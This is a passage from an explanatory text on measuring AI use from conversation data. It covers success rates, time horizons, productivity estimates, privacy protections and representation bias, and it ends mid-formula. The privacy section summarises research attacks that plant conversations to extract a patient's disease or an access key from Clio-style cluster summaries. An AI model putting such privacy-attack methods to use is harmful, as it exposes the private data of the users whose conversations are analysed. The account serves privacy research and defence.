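In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025. The answers cover five things:

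| Measure | What Claude estimates |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Time the task would take with and without AI, and whether there were several tasks |
| Skill | Schooling needed to understand the prompt and the answer, and whether the user could have done the task alone |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use |
| Autonomy | How much decision-making the user left to Claude, from 1 to 5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task |

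Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions.

Anthropic compared the Claude.ai labels with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback. It describes the measures as "directionally accurate" but warns against treating them as exact. When Claude rates success, it is also grading its own work, and model judges may favour their own answers.

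Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of API records. Each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. The classifier can't see what came before or after, so the lower figure doesn't mean that half of business use fails. If a program asks Claude to find a file and then to edit it, the first record alone may look unfinished.

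More complex tasks appeared to save more time but failed slightly more often. On Claude.ai, the average speed-up was 9 times for prompts that took 12 years of schooling to understand and 12 times for those that took 16 years. The success rate was 70% for tasks that required less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level ones. Complex tasks still had a larger estimated speed-up after adjusting for this difference in success.

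### Two ways to measure a task horizon

Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. In the API data, they fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and a fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Success fell more slowly on Claude.ai, where extrapolating the fitted line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours.

These figures resemble the time horizon used by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gives every model the same tasks and times skilled people on them. According to Anthropic, METR's figure was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the November conversations. The Claude.ai estimate is more than nine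 times as long for much the same model.

Success rates estimated from conversations can be higher than benchmark scores, partly because users choose which tasks to bring to a model. If a model can do 30 out of 100 eight-hour tasks, a benchmark that includes all 100 gives a success rate of 30%. Users who can roughly tell which tasks will work might bring the model only 40 of them and succeed with 28, for a rate of 70%. That rate is correct for the tasks users chose, but it is too high for eight-hour tasks in general.

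Users also split up long tasks and correct the model along the way. Suppose a task has eight steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Unaided, it will complete the whole task 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If the user notices every mistake and the model gets a second try at each step, the success rate rises to 96% per step and 72% for the whole task. Some of that success is due to the user's checking. API records have no such exchanges, which may be why their curve is steeper.

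Claude's estimates of task length could also contribute, because random errors in them would flatten the curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Anthropic also plots averages for O*NET tasks, so its curve compares kinds of work and doesn't follow individual requests as they get longer.

METR's figure rises with newer models, and Anthropic puts it at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the November sample. The curve from usage data might not rise the same way as models improve, because people give better models harder work. Unlike a benchmark, which measures how far a model can get alone, usage data measures how well people and models do together on the work people choose to share.

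### How much time people save

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes the method behind the speed-up figures. For each of 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need without AI and how many minutes the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude shortened them by about 80%. In the most extreme example, people developed teaching material in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

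Anthropic checked the estimates by rewording the prompt, which hardly changed them, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. It also had Claude estimate how long 1,000 real software tasks took, based on their titles and descriptions. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

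Both checks cover only the time a person would need without AI, not the time users spent with Claude, which is just as important for the result. The comparison with recorded times covers only software, so it offers little support for estimates about teaching or law.

METR (2026) measured the time spent with AI more directly, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It counted every ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, and used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff members.

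METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. The staff specialise in their work, so even without AI they would have been faster than a typical engineer. They also used AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample of eight finished pieces of work, these extras made up about 47% of the estimated time. People also don't use Claude Code all day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in 8, which is 2.5 times as fast overall.

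### From minutes to national productivity

Anthropic also calculated what its estimates would mean for the US economy if everyone adopted AI over ten years and the models got no better. It added up the gains across tasks:

gain = Σ wᵢ · ln(time without AI / time with AI)

where wᵢ is the share of US wages that goes to task i. Tasks that didn't appear in the data count as having no gain. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth per year, which would roughly double the recent rate.

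The January 2026 report accounted for failed tasks by multiplying each task's gain by its success rate. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data.

This adjustment is probably too small because it ignores the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose AI shortens a one-hour task to 12 minutes and succeeds 67% of the time. Multiplying the logarithm of the fivefold speed-up by 0.67 gives an adjusted speed-up of 2.9 times. But a person whose attempt fails has lost 12 minutes and still has an hour of work to do, so the expected time is 12 + 0.33 × 60 ≈ 32 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.9 times.

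Bottlenecks could lower the figure further. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. When Anthropic kept the allowance for failure and also assumed that the tasks in a job are hard to substitute for one another, the estimates fell to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

The choice of which tasks to include matters even more. The January calculation used only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million. Including every task with at least 15 would have raised the estimate from 1.8 points to about 5, so the method can't estimate the national gain to within a factor of two. Anthropic says it chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, which means the January estimate doesn't independently support the earlier one.

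### Do people get better at using AI?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

They might have brought easier tasks, but the choice of task explains only part of the gap. When Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

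The rest could come from learning or from differences between the users. Early users may have had more technical skill from the start, and people who get poor results may leave. For example, if half of newcomers succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, newcomers average 65%. If everyone in the weaker half leaves within six months, the remaining users will average 70%, 5 points more than newcomers, even though nobody has improved.

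Following the same people over time would separate the two explanations. Comparing groups can be misleading, as the Copilot data show. The range of tasks in the data grew over nine months, but Tomlinson and colleagues cite another analysis of the same period which found that individual users narrowed their range. The growth probably came from new users. Anthropic fairly calls its result consistent with learning by doing, but the result doesn't prove that a company's staff will improve with practice.

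### Longer requests to Codex

Agents let people hand over much larger pieces of work in one message. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. A small model, GPT-5 mini, estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request.

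| Share of users with at least one request of | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| 8 hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These shares would rise even if requests stayed the same length, because someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one. If all users were alike and the mix of requests hadn't changed, it would take 2.8 times as many requests per user to explain the first row and about 14 times as many to explain the second. Since no single increase can explain both rows, requests very likely got longer.

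How much longer the tasks take is less certain. Johnston and colleagues tested the model's time estimates on 1,000 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the five fastest human times. This shows that the model can tell quick puzzles from slow ones, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise a full day's work, particularly outside programming.

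The study measures what people asked Codex to do, and Codex may have failed at many of the eight-hour requests. The first message of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Later messages may include requests to fix Codex's mistakes as well as to refine its work.

### After the conversation ends

Users often check results outside the chat. By Claude's estimates, the average Claude.ai task in January's report would take a person 3.1 hours without AI and took 15 minutes with it, which is about 12 times faster. If the user then spends an hour checking the result, the task is only about 2.5 times faster. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for this checking time, and notes that controlled trials have usually found smaller time savings than the 80% it estimated.

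A transcript also rarely shows whether anyone used the output. METR found that its model judge tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining. The judge evaluated each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone abandoned a session and started again in a new one.

Software work sometimes leaves better evidence. Epoch AI estimated how long people would have needed to produce the code that the public Codex project had accepted. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the accepted code would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Few other kinds of work leave a public record of acceptance. Anthropic, for example, could not find out whether Mr Reyes paid after getting Dana's letter, though her clinic could.

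Usage data omits tasks that people never bring to AI. An activity below the Copilot study's threshold adds nothing to an occupation's score, whether the AI is bad at it or nobody has thought to ask. High success rates in usage data therefore can't show how well AI would do the rest of a job.

### What the estimates are good for

Defenders can reply that these methods need only track change. If a judge overstates success by 10 points every month, a measured rise from 60% to 65% still reflects a real rise of 5 points. Transcripts accumulate as people work, so researchers don't have to write tasks or hire participants. The January report covered a million Claude.ai conversations about two months after they took place. No field experiment could match that scale and speed.

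Trends in these estimates are easier to trust when the change is large. The share of Codex users with an eight-hour request grew twelvefold in five months, and errors in the model's estimates would have to shift a lot to produce that increase. Smaller changes could come from changes in the users or the classifier. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations. If personal requests succeeded 78% of the time and all others 61%, that shift alone would raise the overall success rate by about one percentage point, even if Claude had not improved.

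Even a large, real change in transcripts does not necessarily mean an equal change in output. METR proposes testing this directly by estimating time savings from the transcripts of people in a controlled trial and checking whether the estimates predict the gain the trial measures.

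## Protecting privacy in usage data

Dana's conversation in the earlier example included a patient's name, the fact that he had been to a physiotherapy clinic and the amount he owed. Other people paste in contracts, source code and plans for unannounced products. AI companies have to remove such details or make them less specific before they publish usage data, which limits what researchers can learn from the data.

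### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, after replacing each user's name with a code. Journalists then identified one woman from the content of her searches, as d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. A combination of ordinary facts can be as distinctive as a name. If a summary mentioned a physiotherapist in a small Ohio town who was trying to collect $400 from a patient, a neighbour might recognise them both.

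d'Entremont and colleagues tested this risk on Google searches anonymised for release to rival search engines under EU law. They used public sources, such as conference programmes, to build profiles of 98,501 people and then looked for those people's searches. Google confirmed matches for 0.094% of them, or about 93 people. Each match took about three hours and cost €105. The researchers considered the risk insignificant because it was below their threshold of 0.47%, although some of their alternative assumptions put it above the threshold. The risk to any one person was small, but €105 wouldn't deter someone determined.

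They also point out that the EU's rules protect the people who type searches but not the people they search for. Chat records raise the same problem, since Dana can change her account's privacy settings but Mr Reyes has no say in what happens to his name.

Another common safeguard is a minimum group size, which hides each person among others. This is the idea behind k-anonymity, where k is the smallest group allowed. But if everyone in a group of 50 has the same illness, knowing that someone is in the group reveals their illness. Readers can also work out some hidden results by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. And if one person wrote 49 of the 50 conversations in a group, the group's size doesn't protect whoever wrote the other one.

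### Leaks from cluster summaries

Two studies from 2026 measured how much private information gets through these safeguards. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 invented conversations, then grouped the conversations into clusters by topic. When the published summaries quoted examples from the conversations, they leaked at least one planted string from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

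Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and had a program remove anything that looked like an identifier. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The size limit removed only 22 clusters, so at least 28 of the 50 that had leaked were large enough to publish, and the program must have prevented those leaks. The identifiers were easy to detect, though, because the program searched for the same patterns that Mehta had planted. It would miss a description such as "the only physiotherapist in town". Mehta's results are a good reason not to quote users in summaries, but they are weaker evidence about Clio, which has a model write its descriptions without private details.

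*CLIOPATRA* tested Clio's design against an attacker who adds conversations to the data to learn about someone else's. The researchers attacked a local copy, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed invented medical chats with about 1,000 real chats from WildChat, then tried to identify a patient's disease from the cluster descriptions. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. A model given only those facts guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. When the cluster descriptions were added, the best attack succeeded 39% of the time if Claude models ran the system and 81% if Qwen models did.

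The study's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen set-up, with a version that answers only when it finds the disease in a description. With Claude models, this version answered in 17% of cases and was always right.

The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure is the most relevant because Anthropic's studies typically use hundreds of thousands of conversations.

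Across four families of models, the attack exposed a disease in 163 descriptions. Clio's final safeguard, a model that grades each description for privacy, flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top mark, partly because they contained no names and the symptoms were common. The details were harmless individually but pointed to one person when combined.

Trade secrets also leaked in a smaller test, where the attacker recovered a company's access key from 56 of 100 programming chats. The chats included an instruction to the AI to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made leaks more likely.

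### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026 it published a fuller assessment, in which it called an attack with planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Attackers wouldn't know when Anthropic was sampling or what a study was about, and their conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass human review.

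Random sampling is the most convincing part of this reply. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during a study and Anthropic samples 250,000. An attacker could get 49 planted conversations into the sample by submitting about 20,000. But the victim's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion, and the attacker can't improve those odds. Human review is less reassuring, because a version of the attack designed to produce innocent-looking descriptions worked about as often with Claude models as the original attack.

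Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from data it was about to publish. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes. *CLIOPATRA* argues that this audit doesn't rule out its attack. Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published data, but outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it.

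### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a company publishes, whatever an attacker already knows. It works by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Including a record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection.

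Suppose 60 conversations are about unpaid clinic bills, including Dana's. Before publishing the count, a program adds a random whole number, positive or negative, with the probability of each number proportional to e^(−ε|number|). With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average. Suppose the program publishes 67. It must have added 7 if Dana's conversation is in the data, or 8 if it isn't. Adding 7 is only 1.105 (e^0.1) times as likely as adding 8, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Dana's conversation was included would now put it at 52.5%.

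An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 60,000, but it is a sixth of Dana's 60. It is also two-thirds of 15, the minimum number of conversations for a task to count as using AI in Anthropic's first Economic Index. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for rare occupations. With ε = 1, the noise would average less than one conversation, but the protection would be weaker. Privacy budgets also add up across releases, so a company that publishes the same conversations by task, by state and by month uses its budget three times.

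Descriptions of clusters are harder to protect than counts. Tamkin and colleagues said that Clio's rich text made formal privacy guarantees difficult. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that provides such a guarantee. The system adds noise when it forms clusters and when it counts how often keywords from a fixed list match each cluster. A model then writes each description from the top keywords alone, without seeing the conversations, so it can't copy names from them.

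This protection made Urania miss many topics. Compared with a simplified version of Clio, it captured 72% of topics with a total ε of about 17, but only 8% with an ε of about 5. The number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. Even slightly tightening the protection cut the number of clusters by 11% and the topics captured by 36%, which suggests that whole kinds of conversation disappeared. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds, but they probably included unusual work.

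Urania did better than Clio's privacy grader in the *CLIOPATRA* tests. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise can therefore help in practice even when the formal guarantee is very weak, as it is at an ε of 25 (e^25 is about 72 billion). With Qwen models and an ε of 50, the attacker was right every time.

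By November 2026, Google had used Urania on a much larger dataset. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so no single conversation could make any published result more than about 4% more likely. The paper still reported over 800 clusters, on subjects such as restaurant menus and floor plans, because noise matters less in a large dataset. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests for different purposes.

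The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so heavy users, who may well be using AI for work, get the least protection. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limit rises from 1.04 to about 7.4 (e^(50 × 0.04)).

### How three companies limit access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all use software to remove personal details and publish only combined results, but their other rules differ:

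| | Anthropic, 2026 pilot for outside researchers | OpenAI, ChatGPT studies | Microsoft, Copilot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Cluster descriptions and counts | Counts of preset labels | Scores for work activities and occupations |
| Review | Legal and privacy teams, then staff who read every cluster description | Pre-approved queries | Microsoft's ethics board |
| Left out | Business customers | Business customers, under-18s and people who opted out of AI training | Users outside the US |

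*CLIOPATRA* acknowledges that OpenAI's preset labels leave less room for leaks than Clio's free text. But preset labels can't reveal a kind of work that nobody thought to list. According to United Nations University, the ChatGPT study ran its queries in a secure "data clean room" that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. OpenAI (2026) also applies differential privacy to Signals, its regular release of ChatGPT statistics.

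Anthropic says nobody, including its own employees, sees the underlying conversations when it uses Clio for research. However, people do read some conversations to test the labels, as they did for the first Economic Index.

Tomlinson and colleagues report that an institutional review board, a committee that checks research involving people, approved Microsoft's study. The board belongs to Microsoft, so its approval isn't independent, but such boards consider the interests of the people studied as well as the risk of leaks.

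Users' consent to research is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals leaves out people who opted out of having their messages used for training. In the Claude Code part of its pilot, Anthropic used data only from consumers who had opted in to training. Both companies treat a choice about training as a choice about research, although a user might accept one and not the other. People with confidential work are probably more likely to refuse, so these exclusions may remove the kind of work researchers know least about.

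### What outsiders can't check

Outside researchers can examine GDPval's public tasks if they doubt a score, but they can't check a usage figure by reading the conversations behind it. For example, they couldn't run Anthropic's old classifier on newer conversations to see how much of the reported fall in business automation was real.

Even the companies can miss errors. Anthropic found that some questions in its pilot produced misleading categories, and that these are hard to catch when nobody can read the original data. It withheld one entire set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a poorly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

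In the pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and got back only clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy problems, inaccuracies, its own confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block findings because they were inconvenient. It altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed and published everything else the teams received. These are good terms for independent research, but Anthropic chose teams it already knew, and it found the process slow and expensive.

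OpenAI's terms give it a broader say over publication. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) offered outside economists $25,000 grants, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The economists never get access to conversations. They control their study's design and analysis but must coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure accuracy, privacy and "appropriate context", among other things. "Appropriate context" is vague enough to cover a disagreement about how bad a result looks.

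The companies also decide which questions get answered. If a company published figures only for tasks on which its product saves time, those figures could all be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture. Outside studies reduce this problem only if researchers can choose their own questions, as they could in Anthropic's pilot.

### Other sources of data

Public chat collections are the easiest to check because anyone can reclassify the conversations. WildChat has about a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT models and agreed to share their chats for research, though these lean towards casual use. Consent didn't solve the privacy problem, since some sensitive chats were later removed from the collection.

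People can also donate their chat histories, as participants in a four-country study did. Researchers can then ask donors about their jobs and whether they used the answers, which transcripts rarely show. But donors can leave out embarrassing or confidential chats, and employees may not be free to share their employer's information. Donors also can't consent on behalf of other people mentioned in their chats.

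Surveys avoid transcripts and can reach people whose conversations companies exclude from usage data, such as business users. Tucker-Ray and colleagues list the weaknesses of surveys as small samples, short questionnaires, faulty memories and, increasingly, chatbots posing as respondents. A survey can show that accountants use AI every week, but it is less suited to finding out which of their 20 or so tasks they use it for. Anthropic also interviews users, and its interview policy allows it to share responses with outside researchers, subject to participants' choices.

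Supervised access would let approved outsiders work with more detailed data under contracts and technical controls. d'Entremont and colleagues express the overall risk as

R = P(A) × P(D|A)

where P(A) is the probability that someone tries to identify people and P(D|A) is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed and controls reduce the chance of an attempt to one in ten, the overall risk is one in 10,000. The EU already requires Google's parent company to share search data with rivals under such controls. A similar arrangement for chats could let a few outsiders read a random sample on a company's own computers and check its labels. This would do more for trust in usage data than releasing further totals, although it would mean that strangers read some users' conversations.

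### Cleaned files in work benchmarks

Using real client files in benchmarks raises the same problem, which affects both the jobs tested and the contents of the files. The Remote Labor Index left out most legal work for privacy reasons, and APEX-Accounting uses invented companies.

Removing identifying details from a file can also do part of the model's task. Suppose Dana's records list a patient as "M. Reyes" on an invoice and "Reyes, Miguel" in the appointment book, while his payment comes from his wife, who has a different surname. The hard part of reconciling these records is recognising that all three entries refer to the same patient. If someone replaces each name with "Patient 14" before giving the files to a model, that part is already done, and the model's score will overstate how well it would handle the originals.

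Test designers can make cleaned data messy again, as DAYJOB does with its mismatched currencies, but the test then includes only the kinds of mess they thought of. An employer that tests models on its own files, under its usual data protections, doesn't have to clean them first. It could also run the same tasks on cleaned copies to measure how much easier cleaning makes the tasks.

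## Whose work the usage data shows

Even if every conversation were labelled correctly, usage data would cover only the people who use a particular AI product and the tasks they bring to it. People use Claude heavily for programming and very little for cooking, so a count of its conversations gives programming far more weight than its share of the workforce. Using these counts to estimate how much AI affects each occupation can therefore distort the results.

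### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure the imbalance with a ratio. For occupation o on platform p,

ψ = f_p(o) / f(o)

where f_p(o) is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations and f(o) is its share of US employment. A ratio of 1 means that the occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but only 3.4% of employment, so their ψ is about 9.4. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, which gives a ψ of about 0.08. Relative to the number of people employed, computing therefore generates almost 120 times as many conversations.

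The February 2026 data give these ratios for consumer chats and for business use through Claude's API:

| Job family | Share of employment | ψ, Claude.ai | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 9.4 | 15 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
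| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Transport and moving goods | 8.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Yin and Ogut write that the highest ratio is 72 times the lowest, but calculated from the shares in their main table, the ratio for computing is about 400 times the ratio for transport. The figure of 72 seems to come from an appendix table where the ratio for transport is 0.13.

They treat ψ as a description of a platform's users. However, the Economic Index infers occupations from tasks, so ψ can be wrong about the people. Managers, for example, make up 7.1% of US employment. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, but 23% of respondents were managers, about three times their share of employment, though managers may have been keener to respond. In *Work at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports that between 11% and 30% of messages, depending on the user's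 occupation group, involve tasks from another occupation. ψ is therefore better evidence of which tasks a platform attracts than of who uses it.

### Why more conversations don't help

A larger sample of Claude conversations makes the estimate of computing's share more precise, but no more representative of the workforce. Computing accounts for 32% of Claude conversations, more than nine times its share of the workforce. The margin of error around that 32% would be about 0.9 percentage points in a random sample of 10,000 conversations and about 0.09 points in a sample of a million.

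The bias then passes into exposure scores. To find out whether AI is reducing employment, economists give each occupation a score and check whether employment fell more where scores are high. Early scores came from judgements of what AI could do, such as the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory weighted that rubric by Claude conversations, so that the score would also reflect what people use AI for. Yin and Ogut write a score of this kind as

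E_p = ψE + η + u

Here E is the occupation's true exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or help with at comparable quality. The term η is the error that arises because people bring some of the occupation's tasks to the platform more than others, and u is random noise.

Suppose AI could help with half the work in each of two occupations, and both error terms are zero. If ψ is 2 for one occupation and 0.1 for the other, their scores are 1.0 and 0.05. A researcher would conclude that the first is 20 times as exposed as the second, although AI could help with the same share of work in both.

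### Changing only the usage data

To see how much this affects research, Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations, then repeated the calculation with exposure scores based on different usage data.

Yin and Ogut's largest and smallest estimates of the fall in employment both use data from Claude's consumer chats. The largest is 1.9 times the smallest, which they present as the effect of changing the platform. The December 2024 data gave a fall of 0.12 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, the February 2026 data gave 0.22, and Microsoft Copilot's data gave 0.19. Choosing a different data release from the same company can therefore change the result more than switching to another company. Some of the spread may be chance, because a test for differences among the employment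 estimates fell just short of significance. The same test found significant differences for wages and for the share of people in the labour force.

When Yin and Ogut combined Anthropic's usage data with the exposure rubric, the consumer chats implied that AI had reduced employment, while the business data, from the API, implied that AI had increased it. But none of the three API estimates differed significantly from zero. When Yin and Ogut used the conversation shares without the rubric, both sources gave significant negative estimates. These results show that the method is fragile, and they shouldn't be read as evidence that business use of AI creates jobs.

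Because the same classifier labelled both sets of data, Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between the two groups of users. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the classifier may make different mistakes on each set. It reads a whole conversation from Claude.ai, whereas it reads only a single request and response from the API.

They also compared exposure scores using official US job forecasts for 2024 to 2034. Jobs one standard deviation more exposed to AI were forecast to grow 1.5 percentage points slower when the score came from Copilot usage, but 1.7 points faster when it came from ChatGPT usage. The ChatGPT score is crude because it gives every job in a broad group the same value, but a score from a survey of workers also gave about 1.7 points faster growth. Surveys include people who don't use AI, so differences in who uses each platform can't be the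 only reason the results disagree.

None of these figures is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on jobs. In one set of tests, six of the ten scores were associated with different employment trends before 2022, although the paper elsewhere reports no such problem for seven of the scores.

### Reweighting to the workforce

Since both shares in ψ are known, researchers can divide the score by it:

Ẽ = E_p / ψ

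In the example above, 1.0 / 2 and 0.05 / 0.1 both give the correct exposure, 0.5. When Yin and Ogut applied this reweighting to the score based on Claude and the rubric, the estimated fall in employment shrank by 93%, from 0.14 points to 0.01. The Copilot estimate shrank by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.11. They expected a smaller change for Copilot because its scores reflect the make-up of the workforce more closely, though two cases are too few to confirm the pattern. In Massenkoff and McCrory's published result, forecast job growth over the decade was 0.70 points slower for each standard deviation of exposure. Reweighting reduced that difference by 45%, to 0.38 points.

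Dividing by ψ can't correct for which of an occupation's tasks people bring to the platform. Suppose lawyers spend half their time drafting documents, which AI can do, and half in court, where it can't help, so their true exposure is 0.5. If 90% of the legal conversations on the platform are about drafting, the reweighted score is 0.9. To correct this, researchers would need to know how a representative group of lawyers divides its time, measured with the same list of tasks as the platform data.

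Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. For the Claude score, the true effect would lie between 0.01 and 0.14 points. This holds only if people's choice of tasks biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. That assumption is reasonable if early users pick the most rewarding tasks in every job, but nobody can check it with current data.

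The shrinkage may also overstate the bias. Yin and Ogut's formula divides by ψ, which magnifies random errors wherever ψ is small. An error in the score for food preparation would grow about twelvefold. Random errors in a score usually pull estimated effects towards zero, so they could account for some of the 93% reduction.

The new ranking is another reason for caution. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. All three are very large occupations, which suggests that the reweighted score partly measures occupation size. If a score consists only of conversation shares, reweighting removes all its information about AI, because dividing f_p(o) by f_p(o)/f(o) leaves f(o), the occupation's share of employment.

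The choice of weights still has practical consequences. Yin and Ogut imagined a government dividing a $10 billion retraining fund according to exposure. Weighting by conversations would send $3.87 billion to well-paid occupations in which most workers have degrees, while weighting by workforce would shift that money towards middle-wage jobs. A government that relied on conversations could wrongly conclude that occupations missing from the data are safe from AI.

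### Chats compared with a survey of workers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they sample workers, including those who don't use AI. In a working paper for Equitable Growth, Bick and colleagues used four waves of a national online survey from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in each. Employed respondents saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for.

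The survey suggests that ψ partly reflects real differences in use. Bick and colleagues found that 81% of computer programmers used AI at work, compared with 11% of fast-food and counter workers. This sevenfold difference is far smaller than the 120-fold gap between computing and food preparation in Claude conversations. The rest of that gap could come from how often people use AI, which product they choose and how the classifier labels their chats.

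AI use is also much more concentrated in chat data than in the survey:

| | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten most common tasks, out of 332 | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Share of the most common task | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
| Most common task | Directing an organisation's operations | Editing written material | Designing computer systems or applications | Gathering information from sources |
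| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

An earlier version of the paper, which Yin and Ogut quote, found a similar gap. The top 5% of tasks made up 57% of AI use in chat data but 19% in the survey.

Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from how classifiers match chats to O\*NET tasks. Over 15% of ChatGPT use falls under editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Far more people edit documents, but for most of them O\*NET includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. If an economics professor asks ChatGPT to analyse data for a paper, the right label is researching topics in their field. A classifier without information about the user's job may instead assign "analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors, so the professor's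 work counts towards another occupation.

The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement, because a few very common tasks dominate them. The editing task alone accounts for half of the total squared difference between ChatGPT and the survey. When Bick and colleagues compared only the order of the tasks, the correlations with the survey rose to 0.40 for ChatGPT, 0.57 for Claude and 0.35 for Copilot. Some differences may also reflect changes in how people use AI over time, since the Copilot data come from 2024 and the Claude data from a release in March 2025.

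Counting chats and counting workers would give different results even with perfect labels. The number of chats about a task is proportional to

ω × a × n

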